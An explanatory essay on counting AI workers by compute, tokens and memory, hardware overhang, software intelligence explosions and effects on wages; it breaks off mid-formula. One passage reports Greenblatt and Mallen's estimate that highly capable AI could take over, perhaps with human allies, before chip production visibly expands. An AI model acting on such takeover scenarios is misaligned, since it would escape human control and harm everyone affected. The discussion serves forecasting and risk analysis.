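An AI program may need much more or much less hardware than a brain to do a day's work, so in October 2025 Epoch AI tried counting AI workers by their output. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI could generate in a day with GPT-5, then its leading model, and divided by the number of tokens that a person's day of work would take.

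Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token count in two ways and settled on 19 trillion. The first estimate was based on computing power. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents running finished models, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT probably handled 4 billion messages a day, averaging perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and other companies' software added about a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion.

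The second number is harder to pin down. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

But a token from GPT-5 may achieve less than a token's worth of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, so a working day would take 0.8 to 8 million:

19 trillion ÷ (0.8 to 8 million) ≈ 2.4 to 24 million workers

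Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated that OpenAI could run 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Counting in brains gives a far smaller number for the same hardware. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gets through 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so:

10²⁵ ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 116,000 brains

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and says it is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 60 to 70 times as large.

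A factor of three comes from the hours, because each brain runs all day in the brain count, while each worker stops after eight hours in the token count. The remaining factor of twenty comes from how little computing GPT-5 uses. Sharing 10²⁵ FLOP among 7 million workers gives each one 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for an eight-hour day, or about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is a twentieth of Carlsmith's best guess, though still inside his range.

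The difference is larger per token. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about eight tokens a second, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses more than 10¹⁴ FLOP on each. GPT-5 uses a few hundred times less per token, but it loses part of that advantage because it uses far more tokens than a person would. The comparison is a bit unfair to the brain, which is also handling vision, balance and learning. GPT-5 also couldn't do everything a worker does, so the comparison doesn't show that 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough for all of a worker's tasks.

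Epoch AI also assumed that OpenAI's chips would run at only 5 to 30% of their top speed. At the full 16-bit speed assumed in the table of brains, the same hardware would count as 480,000 brains instead of 116,000. Most of the slowdown comes from waiting for data from memory.

### Why memory sets the limit

A language model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once and stores the results in a kind of working memory called the KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the same text again. It then generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, along with the KV cache of each user they are serving.

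*Is a compute crunch coming?* works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200s. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576,000 gigabytes a second. With 8,000 tokens of prompt, each user's cache takes up about 0.28 gigabytes. The reading time for each round of tokens, one for every user, is therefore:

(500 + 0.28 × users) ÷ 576,000 seconds

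A single user would wait 0.87 milliseconds per token, nearly all of it spent reading the parameters. When the chips serve many users together, they read the parameters only once per round, but they must read a separate cache for each user. Each extra user adds about 0.5 microseconds of reading to a round but only about 0.3 microseconds of arithmetic, so faster arithmetic would hardly help.

This is a particular problem for agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent accumulates files, instructions and the results of its earlier steps, and has to keep referring to them. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' input was text they had already processed.

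At 128,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6's cache would grow to about 4.5 gigabytes. An agent generating 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed users find acceptable, would need the chips to read 157 gigabytes of cache every second. Epoch AI estimates that chips achieve only about 30% of their advertised memory speed in practice. After reading the parameters, a rack would have enough memory speed left for about 1,000 such agents, or 14 per chip. Speculative decoding can roughly triple that number. A small model guesses the next several tokens and the large one checks them all together, so the chips read the parameters and caches fewer times.

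Applied to all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s, Epoch AI's model of the hardware gives these totals for Kimi K2.6:

| Tokens in each prompt | Tokens generated per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Making a prompt sixteen times as long reduces output by a factor of forty, because a longer prompt takes up more memory and requires much more arithmetic in the first stage. An agent can avoid repeating that arithmetic by keeping its cache, but the cache then takes up memory between steps.

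### Counting in agents

Epoch AI's newest count, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), is based on high-bandwidth memory, which limits both how many AI chips manufacturers can make and how many agents each chip can run. Li and Bye take the memory that suppliers shipped in 2025 and should ship in 2026 and 2027, work out how many GB300s it could equip, and multiply by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind coding tools such as Claude Code.

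The world's chips could run an estimated 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, the most capable available. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The choice of model affects the total far more than the uncertainty about memory shipments does. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the same chips could run only 30 to 60 million agents using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model. The DeepSeek agents could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers, more than twice the world's workforce. However, agents that need less hardware are usually less capable. Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI called the best open model in May 2026, had a score on a general index of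 capabilities close to the one GPT-5 had achieved the previous August.

Chip sales give an estimate of how many agents fit on a chip. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, buyers will have added about 130 million H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, the same capacity as about 50 million GB300s. Each GB300 would run between 0.6 and 3 frontier agents, or nearly 40 agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro.

At Carlsmith's best guess, 130 million H100-equivalents also match 130 million brains, which is within Epoch AI's range for frontier agents. This agreement looks odd because Epoch AI's 2025 method gave about 60 times as many workers as brains. The difference is partly that agents and digital workers are different units. An agent running day and night at 35 tokens a second generates 3 million tokens a day, which the 2025 method would count as the daily output of 0.4 to 13 people. Frontier models also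 now take more computing power to run, and agents keep longer records in memory than the chatbot of 2025 did. The two totals are therefore close mostly by coincidence, so their agreement is poor evidence for Carlsmith's estimate.

Nobody knows whether there will be enough paying work for so many agents. If only a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Li and Bye project revenues of roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even assuming the recent fivefold annual growth continues. Many agents might therefore sit idle, or their prices might have to fall sharply. But evidence from May 2026 pointed towards a shortage. Token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens that chips could generate with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold.

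### Inference is growing faster than FLOP/s

Because memory matters so much, counts based on arithmetic miss part of the growth in what chips can do. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index that combines a chip's arithmetic speed with its memory and its communication with other chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used this index and chip sales to find that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

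Newer chips have improved more in memory than in FLOP/s. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 76% more memory. It can therefore serve more agents, even though it counts as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI separately estimates that the total speed of the high-bandwidth memory shipped with AI chips has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. That is close to Li's 4.6, which is what we would expect if memory is the main constraint on agents.

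The number of agents could therefore grow faster than the number of brain-equivalents, even if AI software stopped improving. A projection based only on FLOP/s would have missed more than half of the past year's increase.

### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Software has been improving too, so each chip can run more workers of a given ability every year. The price of reaching a fixed score on a test reflects improvements in both hardware and software.

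Up to 2025, that price was falling about five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Later data show a faster fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08).

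Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, cites an especially striking example of falling AI prices. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam, for about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question. The cost fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

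Cheaper chips explain only a modest part of the thirteenfold drop. The performance per dollar of AI chips has been rising by a factor of 1.49 a year, which leaves:

13 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 8.7

On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for about a sixth of the fall. That estimate is probably too low because it measures hardware in FLOP/s. If the ability to run agents has grown 4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8 times as fast as arithmetic, a dollar's worth of chips runs about 1.49 × 1.8 ≈ 2.6 times as many agents each year as the year before, and hardware's share rises to more than a third. The two growth rates cover different periods, so the true share could be higher or lower.

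The rest comes from better algorithms, smaller models that match older large ones, and competition between sellers. Competition can lower a price without letting a chip run any more agents. One way to exclude it is to look only at open models, because any company can offer them and sellers can't charge much above cost. If we also remove the effect of cheaper hardware, algorithms seem to have become about three times as efficient each year. With the computing power sold growing 2.5-fold a year, newly sold chips would be able to run about 7.5 times as many workers of a fixed ability each year.

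Customers' bills don't necessarily fall this fast. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. After adjusting for capability, Zhu found that prices roughly halved each year, much slower than a thirteenfold drop. One likely reason is that Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including customers who stay with a more expensive model. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than the price per token fell.

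Zhu's quality adjustment is also fragile. Test questions sometimes leak into training text, which makes models look better than they are. Excluding the suspect benchmarks barely changed the models' ranking, but it shifted the measured rate of price change by two thirds of the whole decline. Roodman and Bye also rely on benchmarks, so a similar problem could affect the thirteenfold figure.

The cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose three- to eighteenfold a year up to 2025, because new models were larger and spent longer reasoning. A company that always wants the best model may get fewer agents for its money each year, even as agents with last year's abilities become almost free.

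### Tasks and whole jobs

All these counts measure hours of work on tasks that AI can do. Jobs usually include other tasks too, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 couldn't do some of them however much computing it used. Running more copies wouldn't help with those. If an agent does nine tenths of an analyst's work and a person has to do the rest, the number of available people still limits how many analysts' jobs get done.

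Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a later trial, in November 2026, in which researchers gave real tasks from the organisation to six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The trial covers one small employer with unusually demanding research work, so it is weak evidence about work such as answering customers' emails. But it is a good reason to be careful about reading "140 to 700 million full-time employees" as the size of a workforce.

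Counting hours can also understate what AI can do, because AI can work faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 one leading AI company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. They would do as many hours of human thought as 50 million workers at human speed, but could finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner.

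Speed is most useful when each step depends on the one before, while large numbers of workers help only if someone can divide up the work. In a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of automated researchers, progress in AI research might be limited by how well they can split a problem into parts, coordinate their work and combine the results.

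## Would AI advance suddenly if the hardware were already in place?

Cheap hardware may affect how abruptly human-level AI arrives, as well as when. If someone wrote the first program able to do everything a human researcher does, and the world already had enough chips to run millions of copies, AI researchers could outnumber human ones within days. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang, meaning that the hardware already in place exceeds what one new AI system needs, so many copies, or faster ones, can run at once.

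### Early and late arrivals

Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that how suddenly AI advances depends on whether hardware or software is holding back human-level AI. If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer, and it will use nearly all the computing they can pay for. They can't run many more copies until they get more computers, so progress afterwards follows the growth of hardware. If software is the obstacle, computers keep getting cheaper until someone finds the missing idea. The program then needs only a small part of the hardware its makers own, so they can run many copies at once.

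*Why early singularities are softer* concludes that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual intelligence explosion, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg found it hard to make a coherent case for an explosion that was both late and gradual.

For example, suppose running one human-level AI initially costs $100 million a year, the largest project can spend exactly that much, and computing per dollar grows by 49% a year.

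| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software ready in year 0 | 1 copy | 54 copies | 2,900 copies |
| Software ready in year 20 | None | None | 2,900 copies |

Both projects can run 2,900 copies in year 20. But the first row gives people twenty years to get used to human-level AI, and the second gives them an afternoon. (The first row also leaves out any help that the early copies give with designing chips or software.)

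Sandberg thought the late case was more dangerous. Most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AI systems docile, and the large advantage of being first would tempt developers to skimp on safety. It would also be hard to prepare for, because years of disappointing results would come just before it. The first brain emulation would also arrive with an overhang if gaps in neuroscience delayed it while computers improved.

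Sandberg thought software was a serious obstacle. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much.

### Training leaves chips behind

The hardware used to train a modern AI can run many copies of it, contrary to the 2010 argument's assumption that a computer just big enough to create the first human-level AI has little room for a second copy. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 100 days uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Once it ends, the same chips could run about 12,000 minds at Carlsmith's best guess of the computing power each needs, or 230,000 if each needs only the 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s implied by Epoch AI's count of GPT-5 workers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced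 AI, likewise estimates that a developer able to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies. So even a developer that has spent its whole budget on training ends up with an overhang.

The overhang may be smaller than the number of copies would suggest, because the first AI to match human experts may have to think for a very long time to do so. Forethought notes that if it needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

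Some of the benefit of plentiful chips also arrives before any breakthrough, because the chips are already running slightly weaker models. If last year's model could do 60% of a researcher's tasks and this year's can do 70%, the new model adds to a large amount of work that machines are already doing. Plentiful chips therefore produce a sudden advance only if the software also improves suddenly.

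Chips already in use can be reassigned quickly, though. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure computers, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed chips went to other models. A company that suddenly had a much better AI researcher could presumably move chips to it just as fast, including some serving customers, if the company was willing to lose the income.

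It could also seek computing power from outside. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen argue that existing factories could also make more AI chips. When they wrote, AI chips made up around 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips, so production of AI chips could have grown nearly sevenfold without a new factory by displacing chips for phones and other products. There is less room for such growth now, and converting production wouldn't relieve the shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

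### The years since 2020

Since 2020, developers have mostly behaved as if hardware were the limit, raising spending on training 3.5-fold a year. Their models' abilities improved from one large training run to the next instead of appearing all at once. That looks like Shulman and Sandberg's early, gradual case.

By Carlsmith's best guess, however, human-level hardware became affordable around 2015 and the software has still not caught up, which looks like their late case. The two descriptions are compatible because developers had plenty of computing to run a mind but not enough to train one by the methods they knew. This created an overhang in hardware for running AI, while training still cost as much as developers could afford. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, even the overhang in hardware for running AI was small.

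OpenAI may have gone through a small version of the late case, if gw is right that its pre-training progress jumped once it learned to use chips it already had. A pause that stopped large training runs but let chip production continue might lead to a similar jump when it ended. But OpenAI's jump took months rather than days, and its competitors had models of similar ability throughout.

A much more sudden late advance is still possible if Byrnes is right that the brain uses a simple learning algorithm that nobody has found. Whoever found it would have tens of millions of suitable chips to run it on. The smooth trends since 2020 are poor evidence against this, because they come from a different kind of AI.

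### Software that improves itself

Recent debate focuses on what would happen with no new chips. AI that can do AI research would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and these would find still better algorithms. Each round could come faster than the last, or progress could slow as the easy discoveries run out. Forethought calls the accelerating case a "software intelligence explosion", and Greenblatt and Mallen call it a "software-only singularity".

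Forethought illustrates both outcomes with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. The two AIs need three months to write the six papers, and the resulting four AIs need four and a half months to write the eighteen, so progress slows down. If the next doubling instead takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before. The intervals add up to eight months, by which time the software in the model has improved without limit.

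The parameter *r* captures the difference. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software "doubles" when the same chips can do twice as much intellectual work, through either more copies or more capable ones. If AI does all the research and the chips stay fixed, then

time for each doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1) × time for the previous one

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

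| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings (32-fold) | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 296 days | Keeps slowing |
| 1 | The same | 150 days | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long | 105 days | No limit by day 167 |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 73 days | No limit by day 81 |

Real software would reach physical limits before it improved infinitely, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. Even with *r* at 0.7, software improves 32-fold within a year, so a "fizzle" could still bring rapid change.

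The length of the first doubling matters as much as *r*. Forethought estimates that efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and guesses that full automation would shorten this to a month or two. If the first doubling still took six months, five doublings with *r* at 1.4 would take nearly two years instead of 105 days. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore treats the initial speed-up as a separate input, along with *r* and the distance to the limits. The paper notes that three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3. If AI that already matched the best human researchers made six years of progress in one year, it would far surpass people in many fields.

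### Estimating *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in human research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that economists have made the same comparison for crop yields, medicine and whole economies. For computer vision, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for learning to play games from less data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of these are above 1, but the fields aren't much like research on language models.

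Another problem is that counting only the researchers makes *r* too high, because it credits them with all the progress even though their computers improved enormously over the same years. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest algorithmic gains appeared only on bigger computers strengthens this concern. Measuring only efficiency, however, makes *r* too low, because it misses improvements that let AI do new things.

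Greenblatt tried to separate people from computers for language models. The method takes these yearly growth rates:

- algorithmic efficiency: 3.5-fold
- computing used: 4-fold
- research labour: 2-fold, reduced to 1.6-fold because large teams lose time to duplication and coordination

Greenblatt guessed from talking to researchers that a tenth of the computing would make them work 2.5 times more slowly. That gives computing a weight of 0.4 (the logarithm of 2.5) and labour a weight of 0.6. Greenblatt's first attempt at the next step contained a mistake, which a commenter corrected. The returns to labour and computing together are

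ln 3.5 ÷ (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 1.5

With the chips fixed, only the labour grows, so the relevant figure is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, just below the threshold. Greenblatt also guessed that doubling algorithmic efficiency increases the labour available from AI by 1.1 doublings, because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. This raises the figure to 0.99. If the increase were two doublings, the figure would be 1.8.

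The data don't settle the matter, because changing one guess can move the result across the threshold. Greenblatt gave a software-only singularity roughly a 50% chance of being feasible, which he defined as being able to deliver at least five extra years' worth of algorithmic progress. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also found no consensus, but it recommended preparing now for a surprise.

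Greenblatt and Mallen point out that AI could become dangerously powerful without an explosion, for instance after a single burst of faster progress. If AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040, they put the chance at about 60% that it will be able to take over, perhaps with human allies, before it has raised chip production more than tenfold above its trend. The order matters because new chip factories are slow to build and impossible to hide. If developers needed them first, other companies and governments would have time to react, and some would have a say because they controlled part of the supply.

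### Experiments need chips

In setting the weights, Greenblatt assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of computing power. Many AI researchers doubt this, because a fixed stock of chips can train only a limited number of experimental models, however many good researchers there are.

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can't fully replace each other. If *K* is computing, *L* is research labour and *Y* is the pace of progress, all equal to 1 today, then

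*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative and computing stays at 1, *Y* cannot rise above 2^(−1/ρ), however much labour is added. Epoch AI has pointed to a study of American manufacturing in which ρ is about −0.4. If ρ were the same in AI research, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. Estimates from the wider economy range from roughly −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of about twofold to a hundredfold.

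Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The factory studies mostly compare cases in which the ratio of workers to machines differs by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would go six times faster if every colleague were as good as the best, and that alone would reach the maximum speed-up implied by the manufacturing studies. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

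Davidson notes that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing, so the world can run fewer near-record experiments than it could a decade ago. Algorithms still kept improving over that period, which suggests that large experiments are not the only way to learn what works at scale.

Developers were moving to larger computers throughout that decade, which makes that reply less reassuring. A researcher limited to small experiments might have missed most of the transformer's advantage. Still, a ceiling of six looks low for researchers who never ran a pointless experiment and always stopped a failing one early. Davidson thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at about thirtyfold or higher. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone will provide the equivalent of 100,000 times more computing power for training in under a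 year.

OpenAI calls computing a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI fully improves itself and only computing limits the pace.

### Harder ideas and cleverer machines

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion haven't justified their assumptions about growth. Explosive growth often stops. In a well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to a long period of accelerating growth, the population becomes infinite in 2026.

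Thorstad thinks the best-known philosophical arguments for a sudden advance rest on thin evidence. Chalmers defended the idea that smarter designers make proportionately smarter machines by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. That is a single case from the early days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. In Bostrom's model, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. The model assumes that Moore's law needed only a constant research effort, but sustaining it took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971.

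The correction is right, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research effort doubled about four times:

*r* ≈ 21 ÷ 4 ≈ 5

Chips improved faster than ideas became harder to find, so if transistors could have done the research, progress would have accelerated. The value of *r* already accounts for diminishing returns, which prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough to push *r* below 1.

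Thorstad's better objection is that more computing power doesn't bring a proportional gain in intelligence. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear improvements in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. More efficient software might likewise make an AI researcher only slightly better at research.

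Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can answer that the AI doesn't have to get smarter, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many copies. The argument then depends on how useful the extra copies are.

### Dividing up the work

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from the observation that repeating the same research adds nothing, whereas building a second identical factory doubles output. The usual models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to try changes and see the results before they can make better ones.

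Two things limit how much extra hardware can speed up AI research. Some steps in each experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments at once but can't shorten any of them. And a million researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things worth doing, then combine what they learn. Sandberg raised the same doubt in 2010. Trammell adds the idea that the ability to split up research is itself a technology that can improve, for example through software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

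The outcome depends on how fast that technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing research effort, the usual models hold. If it falls behind the effort but still improves faster than the technology the researchers are trying to improve, progress still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster but doesn't make it keep accelerating.

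AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with everything the others know, and they can share code and results immediately. But they also tend to think alike, which could slow research. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Training time could be a significant delay of this kind. In the earlier table, the whole explosion takes 167 days when *r* is 1.4. If each new generation of AI takes three months to train, that is enough time for fewer than two generations. Forethought expects better algorithms to shorten training, and some improvements don't require a new model, but the first few doublings would probably still be slower than the table implies.

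Hardly anyone has measured these limits. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping. The leading companies already have enough agents to try it.

### What the AI companies have measured

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses the figure to track how far AI is building its successors. It also measures how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing.

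If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged AI to have made its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement, which may be harder to automate than writing code. It compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

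OpenAI's September figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June they had run for less time in total than people worked. Suppose, generously, that an agent's day is worth as much as a researcher's. Labour has then grown 4.1-fold, and with Greenblatt's allowances for coordination and computing, research goes

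4.1^(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 1.8 times as fast

An agent's day is probably worth less than that. Researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measures success more directly. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, double the share in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If every new model needs both kinds of work, the second limits how fast development can go.

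The heaviest users at OpenAI used as much as $23,000 of AI a day at list prices, enough to rent about 350 H100s around the clock. Much of the hardware that might have formed an overhang for the first fully automated researcher is already running AI that automates part of a researcher's work.

None of these figures measures *r*, because AI doesn't yet do all the research and the companies kept adding chips. Even if progress clearly accelerated in 2026, it would be unclear how much of the acceleration came from the software. To find out, a company could hold a research group's computing fixed for several months, let the group use each improved model as it arrived, and see whether each improvement took less time than the last.

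## What would cheap machine labour do to wages and growth?

If a machine can do a job, the machine's cost limits what the job pays. An employer who can rent the machine has little reason to pay a person more per hour than:

(price of a machine hour × machine hours needed to replace an hour of human work) + cost of checking the machine's work

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and a machine does the same work equally well and at the same speed. If the machine costs $100 an hour, an employer has no financial reason to replace the bookkeeper, but would save money by replacing a consultant who earns $200 an hour for work the machine can do. If the machine costs $3 an hour, close to the price of renting an H100 in October 2026, the employer saves $27 an hour by replacing the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper then has to accept about $3 an hour or find work the machine can't do.

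A slower machine protects the bookkeeper's pay a little, since the cap rises to $12 an hour if the machine needs four hours to do one hour's work. Checking can matter more than speed. A supervisor on $50 an hour who spends six minutes checking each hour's worth of work adds $5, which is more than the $3 an hour the machine costs. Once the machine costs less than $3 an hour, cheaper chips hardly change the bookkeeper's pay, but more reliable software does because it needs less checking.

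The cap applies to tasks rather than whole jobs. If the machine does nine tenths of the bookkeeping, one person can serve ten times as many clients by doing the remaining tenth. Bookkeepers' pay could then rise or fall, depending on how much more bookkeeping people buy when it gets cheaper.

### Cheap to build, expensive to rent

If a machine that rents for $3 an hour could replace a worker paid $30 an hour, employers would bid against each other until the rent was close to $30. At the server prices given earlier, about $43,600 per chip, an owner charging $30 an hour would recover the purchase price in two months of constant use. Until manufacturers had made enough chips, wages would keep the rent high, and the cost of building the machine would have little effect on rent or wages.

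Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model a case in which AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks, but only with computing hardware that nobody has built yet. While chips are scarce, people still do many of these tasks, so an hour of machine time earns the same as an hour of human time, and both rates fall as more chips are built. Eventually there are enough chips to do all these tasks. People then move to the remaining work and their wages start to recover, while the rent on chips drops steeply until chips earn only an ordinary return on investment.

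So wages do worst in the middle of this process, and they recover only if there is other work to move to. The world is still near the beginning. If Carlsmith's best guess for the computation needed to match the brain is right, the AI chips of late 2026 could add labour equal to only about 6% of the hours people work. If software that could do every office job were released tomorrow, chip rents would probably jump first, with wages falling over the following years as chip factories caught up.

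### Workers from a factory

Robin Hanson, the economist who criticised Moravec's choice of examples, built one of the earliest growth models with machine workers. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for output:

*Y* = *A* *L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ

Here *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, including education. Hanson changes the model by letting *L* include machines that can replace people. While computers are expensive, nobody buys such machines, and wages rise with output per person. Once the machines are worth buying, investors keep adding them until using a computer as a worker earns no more than using it in any other way. From then on, human wages fall as fast as computer prices do.

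If *a* is the growth rate of technology, *h* that of the human population and *p* the rate at which computers get cheaper, output grows at a rate of

(*a* + α*h* + γ*p*) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, so *p* is about 35%. Without machine workers the economy grows at a familiar pace:

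(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 4.3% a year

With them, labour's 0.25 moves over to computers:

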